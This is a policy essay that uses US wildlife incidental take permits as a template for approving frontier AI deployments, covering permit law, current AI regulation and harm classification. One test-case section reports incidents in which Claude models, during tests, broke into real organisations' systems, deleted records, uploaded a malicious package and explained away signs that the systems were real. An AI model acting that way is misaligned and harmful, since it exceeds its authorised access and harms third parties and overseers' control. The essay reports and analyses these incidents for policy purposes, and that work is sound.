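# Incidental-Harm Permits as a Template for Approving Frontier AI Deployments

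## How incidental take permits work, and how AI models are cleared for release today

An incidental take permit is a licence under the Endangered Species Act, the main US law protecting wildlife. "Take" is the Act's word for harassing, harming, killing or capturing a protected animal, and take is incidental when it results from a lawful project but isn't the project's purpose. With a permit, a company can build houses or wind turbines knowing that the project will kill some protected animals. In return, the company states the expected harm in advance, commits land or money to reducing and offsetting that harm, and reports on what happens. The US Fish and Wildlife Service issues permits for land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service for marine species.

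Frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) raise a similar problem. A lawful and useful product with hundreds of millions of users will harm some people, so a regulator that insisted on no harm could not approve any such product. A government could instead approve a model's deployment (making it available for use, inside or outside the company that built it) as it does incidental take of wildlife, by permitting a declared and limited amount of side-effect harm. Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for such an incidental-harm permit, so anyone weighing the idea has to start from the wildlife permit and the rules that AI developers already face.

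### The ban on take and the first permit

Section 9 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids any person, including a company or a government body, to take a listed animal. For decades, the agencies' definition of "harm", one form of take, included destroying habitat where this actually killed or injured wildlife, but they repealed that definition in 2026. Offenders face civil and criminal liability, and private groups can sue to enforce the ban (Melinda Taylor, *Pit Bull or Paper Tiger?*, 2026).

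The Act was stricter than many of its supporters had expected. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court blocked a nearly finished $100 million federal dam on the Little Tennessee River because it threatened a small fish, the snail darter. The Court applied section 7, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardise the continued existence of a listed species. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the wording "admits of no exception", even though Congress had authorised and funded the dam. A month later the Senate passed a bill to create exceptions, and it became law that November. It set up a committee of department heads, soon nicknamed the God Squad, that could exempt a federal project.

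None of this helped private landowners. Before 1982 the agencies could permit take only for scientific research and certain conservation work, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Habitat Conservation Planning and Incidental Take Permit Processing Handbook* (2016). Someone with a listed animal on their building site could avoid the animal, abandon the project or break the law.

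The case that changed this arose on San Bruno Mountain, about 3,400 acres of undeveloped land just south of San Francisco. Judge Pregerson (1985) recounts the history in *Friends of Endangered Species, Inc. v. Jantzen*. In 1975 the owners proposed about 7,655 homes and two million square feet of offices and shops. After a local campaign, the county cut the number of homes to 2,235, and a lawsuit over that decision ended in 1980 with the owners selling or donating more than 2,000 acres for parks. Soon after, the Fish and Wildlife Service found that the Mission Blue, a butterfly listed as endangered, lived on the mountain. Any development would kill some of the butterflies and would therefore be illegal.

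Lindell Marsh, the lawyer for the landowner Visitacion Associates, recalled in The Environmental Forum's *Do Habitat Conservation Plans Deserve Wider Implementation?* (2016) that his client then wrote to the Fish and Wildlife Service proposing a "Habitat Conservation Plan" for the whole mountain. The Service's director first answered that the Service didn't do such plans, then agreed to explore the idea. A steering committee formed in May 1980 with the developers, the county, three cities, state and federal wildlife officials and the campaigners who had fought the original scheme. The county hired a consultancy to find out how many butterflies there were and where, by marking, releasing and recapturing them over two years.

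In the *San Bruno Mountain Area Habitat Conservation Plan* (1982), the plan's steering committee estimated that about 18,000 adult Mission Blues and 8,000 Callippe Silverspots, a second rare butterfly, lived on the mountain in spring 1981. Building would destroy the habitat of 14% of the Mission Blues and 8% of the Callippes, though the developers would reclaim at least a quarter of that ground after construction. The committee estimated that the disturbance would raise the Mission Blue's likelihood of extinction by 2 to 5%, and the Callippe's by 1 to 3%. It also found that both butterflies were threatened even without building, because brush was spreading over the grassland they depended on and off-road vehicles were damaging it. If nobody intervened, the committee saw a significant risk that both would vanish from the mountain within 50 to 200 years.

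That finding made the bargain possible. Lot owners would pay $60,000 a year in perpetuity towards clearing brush and restoring grassland, and 793 acres of private land would become permanent open space. The developers could then plausibly argue that the butterflies would be better off than if nothing were built and their decline continued. An AI developer making the same case would need to estimate how users would have fared without the product. The estimate for the butterflies drew on two years of fieldwork and vegetation maps going back to 1932, and most uses of a chatbot have no such baseline.

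Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 1982, while the San Bruno plan was still in draft. The conference report on the amendment called San Bruno "the model" for the new permit and told the agencies to measure similar plans against it. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued the first such permit, for San Bruno, in March 1983.

### From application to revocation

The applicant writes the plan. Government biologists give advice throughout, but the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Habitat Conservation Plans*, its current guide for applicants, leaves the drafting to the party that wants the permit. Under section 10 of the Act, headed *Exceptions*, the plan must specify

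1. the impact that will likely result from the take;
2. the steps the applicant will take to minimise and mitigate that impact, and the funding for them;
3. the alternatives the applicant considered, and its reasons for not using them;
4. any other measures the agency requires.

The marine agency's own rule, eCFR's *Permits for incidental taking of species*, is more exact about what an applicant must declare. The application has to state the anticipated amount, extent and type of take, use the best scientific and commercial data available, and list every source, including conversations with experts. The Fish and Wildlife Service also expects biological goals for each species, monitoring, and a method for adjusting the plan as results come in.

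After receiving an application, the agency announces it in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official gazette, and anyone may send in data or objections for thirty days. The public can see the information in the application at every stage. But Alejandro Camacho, a law professor writing alongside Marsh in The Environmental Forum, complained that the agencies let the applicant decide whether outsiders join the planning, so in many cases the public gets involved only after the agency and the developer have negotiated most of the deal. San Bruno had its opponents on the drafting committee, but many later applicants did not follow that model.

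Granting a permit is a federal action, so the agency also has to review its own decision. Its biologists write an opinion on whether the permit would jeopardise the species, and other staff assess the wider environmental effects. The agency then makes the findings on which the permit depends.

The agency must find that the take will be incidental, as it is when a builder grades a hillside for houses but not when someone nets butterflies to sell them. The project must also be lawful in every other respect. The permit lifts only the ban on take, so a builder still needs planning permission.

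The applicant must minimise and mitigate the impact "to the maximum extent practicable". The duty depends on what the applicant can manage, and in practice the applicant and officials negotiate it. Friends of Endangered Species, an environmental group that sued over the San Bruno permit, wanted the developers to build on a brushy part of the mountain instead of one of the grassland parcels. Officials had considered and rejected that option, partly because it would have damaged wetlands and endangered plants, and the court upheld their choice.

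The agency must also find that the applicant will ensure adequate funding for the plan. On San Bruno Mountain, the annual charge on lot owners provided this funding.

However much the applicant reduces the damage, the agency must also find that the take will not appreciably reduce the species' likelihood of surviving and recovering in the wild. Because this test protects the species rather than individual animals, a permit holder may be allowed to kill many animals from a healthy population but very few from a failing one. An AI permit would need a different limit on harm, because no sensible regulator would accept deaths among a product's users on the ground that the population as a whole was doing well.

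The last finding is that the applicant will carry out any extra measures the agency has asked for. If all the findings favour the applicant and the agency has the assurances it requires that the plan will be implemented, the agency "shall" issue the permit. Officials cannot refuse a permit on the grounds that they dislike the project or think no more houses are needed. A developer of AI models would value that entitlement highly, because approval would depend on meeting known conditions.

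The permit then binds its holder to the plan. The marine agency's permits state the species and number of animals covered and the authorised method of taking, and can give officials the right to inspect. The holder submits monitoring reports. If the agency finds that the holder is not complying, the statute again leaves it no choice but to revoke the permit. Anyone who relies on a permit as a defence in court must prove that it was valid and covered the act.

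Courts review these permit decisions lightly. Friends of Endangered Species argued that the San Bruno butterfly count was unsound because the field crew had recaptured few of the insects it marked and had misidentified some of the ones it recaptured. The judges considered only whether the agency had acted arbitrarily. They upheld the permit because the study described its weaknesses, the Service had sought and answered criticism of it, and the permit could be revoked if later monitoring contradicted it. An AI regulator working under the same standard could approve a model based on unreliable numbers, provided it knew they were unreliable and kept the power to reconsider. The wildlife agencies gave up much of that power in the 1990s, when they began promising permit holders that they would not require more of them if conditions changed.

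### Use of the permit since 1982

Hardly anyone applied for a permit in the first decade. The agencies usually count 10 plans from that period, though a U.S. Senate committee report found 14 permits, covering 440,000 acres. Then the Clinton administration made the terms more attractive, and approvals rose sharply, to 225 plans from 1992 to 1997 and, on Taylor's figures, 918 from 1997 to 2014. By January 2026 more than 1,300 plans were in effect over some 46 million acres. Approvals had slowed by then. The Fish and Wildlife Service approved only 157 plans in the latest ten years, and the main area of growth was the upper Midwest, where wind farms kill endangered bats.

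Taylor attributes the decline partly to weak enforcement. A landowner who doubts that anyone will prosecute has little reason to pay for a permit that protects against it. The other complaint is that a plan can take years and cost millions of dollars. At San Bruno, the formal stage from application to permit took about four months, but it followed more than two years of surveys and negotiation.

A frontier developer that releases a new model every few months could not work to that timetable. Wildlife law partly solves this problem with plans that many projects share. A county or an industry group obtains one large permit, and each builder or fishing crew joins it, in many places just by paying a mitigation fee. Under the marine agency's general permits, a newcomer applies for a certificate, describes its activity and signs a statement that it has read the plan and will comply. An AI developer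 might similarly obtain one permit for a product line and add each new model by certificate. A shared permit suits fishing boats because they are much alike, but successive frontier models may differ in the very abilities that matter for harm.

### Releasing a model in December 2026

A hypothetical AI assistant has 100 million weekly users, who hold 1 billion conversations with it each week. It can also use computers on their behalf to open files, send messages and run programs. Its American developer has finished a new version and wants to release it.

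Under US federal law, the company doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under Section 3(c), which Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) quotes, the order can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. An incidental-harm permit would therefore need an act of Congress, and the administration has stated that it isn't asking for one.

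The order does create a voluntary review. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies develop a classified test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. According to the law firm Pillsbury, earlier reporting had suggested that drafts of the order allowed up to 90 days. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the 30 days run before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners" (outside organisations that get it early), not before the public launch.

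The administration finished the detailed framework over the summer but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* learned from people at White House briefings in August that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capability or a national security risk. Several officials share the review, with no single office in charge. A habitat plan under section 10 is on the public record from the day the applicant files it, but a company outside the White House meetings could not find out what the AI framework contains. The scope also differs, because the AI reviewers are looking for dangerous capabilities, above all in hacking. The new assistant might interest them because it can act on computers, but the executive order gives them no reason to ask how often it misleads a user about a medicine.

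State law comes closer to a general duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. According to Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold most of the expertise, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. Similar laws have followed in New York and Illinois. Under the California law, the invented assistant's developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report on the new version by the day of release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but no state official approves anything before release.

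The California law also sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If one in a million of the assistant's conversations did someone real harm, there would be 1,000 harmful conversations a week, or about 52,000 a year. These could all fall short of the definition because they would be separate incidents with separate victims.

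In the European Union, the AI Act has placed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are the closest that existing law comes to the minimise-and-mitigate half of a habitat plan. The Act has no equivalent of the permit, because a provider doesn't need the European Commission's consent to launch a model, although the Commission can order the provider to restrict,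 withdraw or recall it.

Members of Congress have proposed going further, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a draft bill of its own. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) summarises the bill, which would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Larger developers would have more duties. Large developers would have to report safety incidents and publish a risk framework that covers, among other things, how they decide on deployment. The very largest would also have to hire independent auditors, whom an under secretary in the Commerce Department would license and oversee. The models themselves would not need a licence, so companies would still decide whether to release them.

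In September, Senate aides and others told Reuters that senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block AI models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also require developers of the most capable models to meet a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September they had not published any text or settled how strong the blocking power would be.

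The Senate draft comes closest to a permit of all these measures, because an official could lawfully block a release before launch. But a builder on San Bruno Mountain could not build until the agency had made its findings, whereas a developer under the draft, as Reuters's sources describe it, could go ahead unless the government intervened. Cruz has said that the talks concern catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covers only those risks, the government could stop the hypothetical assistant for helping someone make a pathogen, but would have no authority over the 1,000 harmful conversations a week.

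## Incidental harm and the prohibition behind the permit

An incidental-harm permit has to specify which harms it covers, because the developer would stay liable for all the others. The Endangered Species Act lets the agencies permit take that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of" a lawful activity. Whether take is incidental depends only on the applicant's purpose. Carelessness becomes relevant later, under the condition that the applicant minimise the damage.

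When the victims are people, it is safer to exclude carelessness from the start. Harm from an AI deployment would then be incidental if

1. the deployment is otherwise lawful;
2. the developer foresees harm of this kind and can estimate how often it will happen;
3. the developer neither aims at the harm nor uses it as a means to something else;
4. the harm would still happen if the developer took reasonable care.

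If the developer of the hypothetical assistant built a version for fraudsters to write scam messages with, the victims' losses would be intended. If the developer skipped routine testing that would have shown that the assistant misstates the dose of a common medicine, the resulting poisonings would be negligent. A harm is accidental when nobody had reason to expect it, as when an obscure software fault sends one user's messages to another. A harm is merely possible when it may never happen and nobody can estimate how likely it is.

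The total amount of incidental harm can be estimated, even though each instance looks like an accident to the people involved. A wind farm's operator can't say which bat will hit a turbine, or on which night, but can predict from past seasons roughly how many will die in a year. Similarly, if one in a million of the assistant's conversations does real harm, the developer can't tell which of next week's conversations will do so but should expect about 1,000 of them. Because the developer can foresee this harm, it could declare it in advance and can't later claim to have been surprised.

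### Double effect and unavoidably unsafe products

Moral philosophers draw a similar line with the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of killing in self-defence. In its standard form, someone may knowingly cause harm if the act is not wrong in itself, they intend only the good result, the harm is not their means of achieving it, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die, may meet these conditions, but a pilot who bombs the same people to frighten their government into surrender does not, because their deaths are his means. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that the first pilot must also try to reduce the deaths, even at some risk to himself. Section 10 of the Endangered Species Act similarly requires builders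 seeking a permit to reduce the harm they cause to protected species, and to pay for doing so.

The condition about means would be the hardest to apply to AI. Suppose a developer earns more the longer people talk to its assistant, and trains it to agree with them because agreement keeps them talking. If this worsens a user's delusions, the harm looks like a side effect, because the developer needed the agreement but not the delusions. But if the business depended on some users being unable to stop, their compulsion would be the means of making money. Philosophers have never agreed on how closely a harm must be connected to the chosen means before it counts as intended. In practice, a regulator would have to examine what the developer had trained the assistant to maximise.

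A regulator can find the distinction between intended and incidental harm useful without resolving the critics' objection to double effect, which is that the victims are equally dead either way. A developer that gains nothing from a harm has no reason to resist an inexpensive way to prevent it, whereas one that profits from the harm will look for ways around any limit.

American tort law offers a second comparison. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary published by the American Law Institute in 1965, makes sellers strictly liable for dangerously defective products, meaning that they are liable even if they took all possible care. Comment k to that section makes an exception for products that "in the present state of human knowledge, are quite incapable of being made safe". Its example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injuries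 but protected people from a disease that was nearly always fatal. The seller of such a product is not strictly liable if it prepares the product properly and gives adequate warnings.

Current AI models fit part of that description. Nobody knows how to train a model that never gives dangerous advice. But many individual failures have known fixes, and a failure that every developer shares this year may be avoidable next year because one of them has solved it. Fewer harms would therefore count as unavoidable over the life of a permit.

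The vaccine also differs from the assistant in who bears the risk. A patient who accepts the injection gets both the warning and the protection, but a stranger gets neither if the assistant breaks into their computer while doing a task for its user. Comment k is also narrower than a permit, since it leaves the seller liable for negligence, and a court doesn't decide whether it applies until after somebody has been hurt.

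### Four test cases

The first case is dangerous advice to a user in crisis. A user tells the assistant that he wants to die, and after a long conversation it encourages him. The developer doesn't want this but knows that, at 1 billion conversations a week, some such failures will happen. The harm is incidental if reasonable care would not have prevented it. If the developer had switched off a working safeguard because other users found it annoying, the same harm would be the result of negligence. Counting deaths would not distinguish incidental harm from negligence, so someone would have to investigate at least a sample of the cases.

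A criminal who uses the assistant to break into a company intends the harm, but the developer only foresees it. Anthropic said in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that its safeguards were generally effective but that criminals continually try to get around them. Harm that gets past reasonable safeguards is therefore incidental for the developer, and a permit could cover it without protecting the criminal. Estimates of this harm would be less reliable than estimates of bat deaths at wind turbines, because criminals study the safeguards and change their tactics.

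The third case, an agent that breaks into outside systems while pursuing its task, has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. In each test the model had to break into a fictional target and find hidden text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one to enter a security company's database.

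Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, and TechSpot quoted its phrase "failure of operational security". After a fuller analysis, the company also faulted the models for tending to explain away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to cause harm to finish the task. The investigators reran the Mythos 5 episode from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

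These break-ins were not incidental harm. Anthropic had not predicted them, so it could not have declared them, and an isolated test environment would have prevented them. Whether to call them accidental or negligent depends on how thoroughly a developer ought to check a contractor's set-up.

The next break-in would be harder to call an accident. Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the faulty test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The company's July account of the real tests covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents reported at the time took up six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Neither rate could be used directly in a permit application for the assistant, because the models had been told to attack something and ran without the usual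 safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But a developer that has seen these results can foresee break-ins of this kind, and with data from ordinary use it could begin to estimate how often they happen.

A misconfiguration will not always be to blame. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's exercises. The model had been given internet access deliberately, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

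Claude broke into these systems deliberately, to find the hidden text. If the law attributed an agent's aims to its developer, as it often attributes an employee's to an employer, the harm would count as intended and an incidental-harm permit could not cover it. Congress would have to specify that the developer's own purpose determines whether harm is incidental, or exclude agents' break-ins from the permit.

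The last case is loss of control, in which a developer can no longer correct a model or shut it down. No developer intends this, but nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate how often it will happen. Nor could a regulator rely on its main sanction, revoking the permit, because a developer that had lost control of a model could not withdraw it. For now, loss of control is a merely possible harm rather than an incidental one. It may also be too large a harm for any permit to allow.

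### Why anyone applies for a permit

A permit is an exception to a ban. If the harm is legal anyway, or if nobody enforces the ban, a company has little reason to pay for the exception. Roughly, it gains by applying when

C < pL + B

where C is the cost of the permit and its conditions, p is the chance that someone enforces the ban against a company without a permit, L is what the company would then lose, and B is any other benefit of holding one. Suppose a permit costs $2 million and a successful prosecution would cost $20 million. If B is zero, the permit is worth having only if the chance of prosecution exceeds 10%. If the harm is legal, L is zero and only B remains.

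The Supreme Court relied on the link between ban and permit in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home Chapter of Communities for a Great Oregon* (1995). Landowners and logging interests argued that a company did not "take" an animal by destroying its habitat without intending to hurt it. The Court disagreed 6–3 and upheld the Fish and Wildlife Service's definition of harm. One of the majority's reasons was that Congress had created permits for incidental take in 1982, which strongly suggested that it understood the Act to forbid indirect as well as deliberate take.

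The same decision made the ban hard to enforce. As Taylor reads it, the government or a private plaintiff must show that destroying habitat was the proximate cause (a sufficiently direct and foreseeable cause) of death or injury to an identifiable animal. Clearing a migratory bird's breeding ground while the bird is away for the winter would probably not violate the ban. Even in the breeding season, a plaintiff might need a destroyed nest or a carcass in a bulldozer's tracks. Landowners have no duty to survey their land for protected species, so outsiders seldom know what was there beforehand.

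Few officials are looking for violations, either. Taylor found only a handful of enforcement actions over habitat on private land in the Fish and Wildlife Service's annual enforcement reports for 1999 to 2015, and almost none for 2016 to 2019. A former deputy chief of law enforcement told her that the Service had about 200 agents outside its refuges and had reassigned as many as a fifth of them to investigate international wildlife smuggling. Most of the Service's cases concern people who shot an animal. Even in those cases, the Justice Department has declined since 1999 to prosecute unless it can prove that the defendant knew what species the animal was, which protects a hunter who says he mistook a wolf for a dog.

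Taylor's own evidence complicates her explanation that weak enforcement has reduced applications. Enforcement against landowners was already rare when approvals peaked, so actual prosecutions can't have driven companies to apply. Taylor suggests that past enforcement left an impression that has outlasted it. In the 1990s and 2000s the Service's staff would warn landowners that they had protected habitat, but now they leave landowners to decide whether to apply for a permit. She also points to reputation, and to investors who want proof of compliance before they provide capital. In the formula, the lasting impression is a mistaken estimate of p, while reputation and access to capital are part of a real B.

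An AI developer would face a similar calculation. To win damages, an injured user would have to prove that a particular conversation caused the injury, even though illness, other advice and the user's own choices might also have contributed. The user would have one advantage over a plaintiff who has to find a dead owl, because the conversation probably exists in writing. Whether anyone could use that record would depend on how long the developer kept it and who could see it.

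### The repeal of the "harm" definition

In July 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service repealed the definition that the Court had upheld, and the National Marine Fisheries Service repealed its similar 1999 definition. The agencies argued in the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* that "harm" should mean something similar to the other nine verbs in the Act's definition of take, such as "hunt", "shoot" and "trap", which describe acts aimed at an animal. They also argued that Congress had dealt with habitat separately, by letting the government buy land and restricting what federal agencies may do. Both arguments come from Justice Scalia's dissent in *Sweet Home*.

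The agencies felt free to adopt a dissent because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the Supreme Court's practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They concluded that they must now follow the single best reading. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum gave more practical grounds, saying that the repeal respects private property and gives landowners certainty (quoted in NPR, *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change*, 2026).

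Opponents reply that habitat loss is the main threat to most listed species, and that Congress put "harm" on the list to reach beyond hunting and trapping. They argue that the *Sweet Home* majority relied on the Act's wording, purpose and history, so its reading survives *Loper Bright*. They also note that Congress later amended the Act without changing the definition of take. The Wildlife Society's *The harm of redefining harm* questions how an agency can disclaim the authority to define a word while advancing a new interpretation of it. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026), an environmental group, argued in its complaint against the repeal that the ban keeps commercial projects from driving species to extinction, while the permit gives those projects a reasonable way to go ahead.

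Some commenters on the repeal, which drew roughly 358,000 public comments, warned that landowners would stop applying for permits. The agencies answered that the Act does not ban changes to habitat, so nobody needs a permit or a conservation plan to make them. Existing permits stay in force. The agencies acknowledged that a holder whose only duty was to make up for lost habitat might hand the permit back and stop paying, but they called such cases speculative. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition* adds that there is no transition process for applications already under way.

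A directive that followed in September further reduced the need for the permit. Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, told his staff that killing a protected animal is take only if someone means to kill or capture it. ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026) quotes his example that felling a tree where bats roost is not take unless the logger cut it down to get at the bats. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026) includes another of his examples, a ship that hits a whale unintentionally. Dan Ashe, who led the Service under President Obama, said the directive relieves people of responsibility even for consequences they can easily predict. The Interior Department answered that killing, wounding and trapping protected wildlife remain prohibited.

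Under Nesvik's reading, most incidental take is no longer take, which makes it hard to see why Congress created a permit for it. The agencies answer, as Scalia did, that some cases remain. A crew fishing for an unprotected kind of salmon intends to catch fish, and will unavoidably catch some of an endangered kind. Holland & Hart, a law firm, quotes the agencies' use of this example to reject the majority's argument from the 1982 permit. The example gives the permit a purpose, but it covers very little of what habitat plans have dealt with since San Bruno, where the harm to butterflies did not come from trying to catch them.

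The courts have not settled the matter. Environmental and tribal groups filed three federal lawsuits on the day the rule was published, according to S&P Global's *Environmental, tribal groups sue to block Trump ESA rule changes to habitat* (2026), and 21 attorneys general have also sued. On October 1 the Center for Biological Diversity and its allies asked to add the Nesvik directive to their case, according to their announcement, *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026). On October 7 the Justice Department asked judges in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases without a trial. Fortozo's *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* (2026) reported that these were the first of the challenges to reach that stage and that the department wanted quick rulings.

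The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thinks it highly likely that someone will ask the Supreme Court to revisit *Sweet Home*. It also points out that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has kept its definition of "harass", another form of take, which includes negligent acts. In its *Rescission of the 2018 Principal Deputy Director Memorandum* (2024), the Service had read the intent in that definition as applying to the act rather than to the likely injury. On that reading, a logger who meant to fell a tree could have harassed an owl in it even if he did not mean to injure the owl.

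The executive branch changed the meaning of one word in the ban, and much of the demand for permits may disappear as a result, even though Congress left the permit itself unchanged. If Congress ever creates an incidental-harm permit for AI, it could guard against this by writing into the statute that the ban includes foreseen side effects.

### What an AI permit would be an exception to

No American law forbids AI developers to cause harm in the way that section 9 forbids take. The nearest equivalent is tort law, which lets injured people sue over a negligent design or a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product-liability claims over her son's death go forward in May 2025 against the maker of a chatbot app. The European Union went further in 2024, adopting a directive that extends liability without fault to defective software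 placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

Tort law mostly makes the developer pay for harm after a release and doesn't stop the release itself. A permit could still be valuable to the developer if it provided a defence against tort claims. But the 1,000 people the assistant harms each week would then lose their claims, and would get in return only what the permit required the developer to do.

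Consumer protection law does contain a ban. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair business practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Because the test counts benefits, a very useful product may comply with the Act despite its side effects. A permit would give the developer more certainty, but it would rarely allow anything the law had forbidden.

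The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, bans intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors using it against a developer whose agent broke into a company's computers would face the same question about purpose that now divides the courts in the owl cases. The duty of care in the Senate draft could provide a broader ban if Congress passed the draft and applied the duty to everyday harm as well as catastrophes.

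A new law could forbid either harm caused by a model or the model's release. A ban on harm would follow section 9. Any company could launch a model without a permit, but would face penalties if the model seriously injured people. Developers of harmless models would not have to apply, but enforcement would depend on proving injuries one at a time, which is the wildlife ban's main weakness.

A ban on releasing a frontier model without a permit would be much easier to enforce, because a company can't secretly launch a product to 100 million people, whereas a dead owl may lie undiscovered in a forest. A company could more easily hide a deployment inside its own offices. The drawback is that every frontier developer would need permission, however safe its model. The present administration has ruled out this kind of mandatory licensing under its executive order.

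### Does a permit legitimise harm?

An official who signed an incidental-harm permit would be approving in advance a number of injuries to people, some of them in a crisis and some who had never used the product. A habitat plan approves harm to butterflies in the same way, but injured people have relatives who could read the permit. A developer could answer a grieving family by pointing out that it had stayed within its limit. A government that has accepted 50,000 harmful conversations a year may also find it awkward to call any one of them a wrong.

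Defenders of permits can reply that the harm happens anyway, and that without a permit nobody has to count it. The wildlife directive supports their argument. Western Watersheds Project (2026), in *"Go ahead and kill endangered species," says the Trump Administration*, complained that the directive makes foreseeable killing "legally invisible". Under the federal ban on take, a timber company that knows its logging will kill owls no longer has to estimate how many, tell the public or pay for habitat elsewhere. The assistant's developer is now in the same position with everyday harm. California's law on frontier models requires reports of serious safety incidents, but no federal law requires the developer to estimate how many of its users come to harm.

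Congress could require developers to report harm without permitting any of it. But a company that can be sued over what it finds has a reason not to look very hard, and a permit could reward it for looking. Permits don't guarantee a good count of the harm, either. Taylor notes that many habitat plans have only limited monitoring, and that the Fish and Wildlife Service keeps no central database on how the species those plans cover are doing.

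Limiting the permit's protection to government penalties could answer part of the objection. Injured people could still sue, and an official's approval of the total harm would not decide any individual's claim. At present, though, private lawsuits are most of a developer's legal risk from everyday harm. Unless Congress first created a ban that the government enforced, the developer would be paying for a permit that gave it almost no protection.

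## Declaring the expected harm in advance

To get an incidental-harm permit, a developer would first have to state how much harm it expected. Applicants for wildlife permits have done this since 1982. The agencies use the declared figure to judge the effect on the species and decide how much mitigation to require, and in most permits they also set the allowed take at that figure.

### Units of take and surrogate measures

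The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Calculating Take from Land and Water Use Activities*, a chapter of the wildlife agencies' 2016 handbook, explains how to break a project into separate activities and trace how each one affects animals. For example, building a road may wash sediment into a stream, the sediment may cover the gravel where a fish lays its eggs, and fewer eggs may then hatch. The applicant first estimates how many animals each activity affects, then works out what the losses mean for the population. For each species, the Service also wants the type, causes and duration of take, and it counts indirect deaths, such as those of bat pups whose mother hits a turbine blade.

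The simplest unit is the individual animal, which suits tortoises because surveyors can find and count them. Nesting territories are less exact, since one territory may hold last year's young as well as the breeding pair. Sand skinks, small lizards that burrow in Florida's sand, are so hard to find that surveys often settle nothing. More often than not, the agencies use a surrogate measure, something easier to count that stands in for the harm itself, such as acres of habitat or miles of stream. To use one, they must

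1. describe the causal link between the surrogate and the take;
2. explain why counting the animals is impractical;
3. set a clear standard for telling when the project has exceeded the expected take.

For the Florida panther, the surrogate is acres weighted by their value as habitat. Fisheries can come closer to a real count, because observers on some of the boats record the protected animals caught and a statistical model extends their figures to the rest of the fleet. Whatever the unit, officials must be able to measure it and enforce a limit based on it.

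A surrogate's reliability depends on its causal link to the harm. The Service warns that climate change can break this link, for example by bringing in a new competitor so that the same acre supports fewer animals. When the agencies proposed adding surrogates to their rules for federal projects, Dennis Murphy and a co-author objected that the proposal lacked essential details on how to choose and validate one, according to Endangered Species Law and Policy's *New Article Takes Stock of Federal Agency Proposal to Use Surrogates*.

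### Predicting eagle deaths at wind farms

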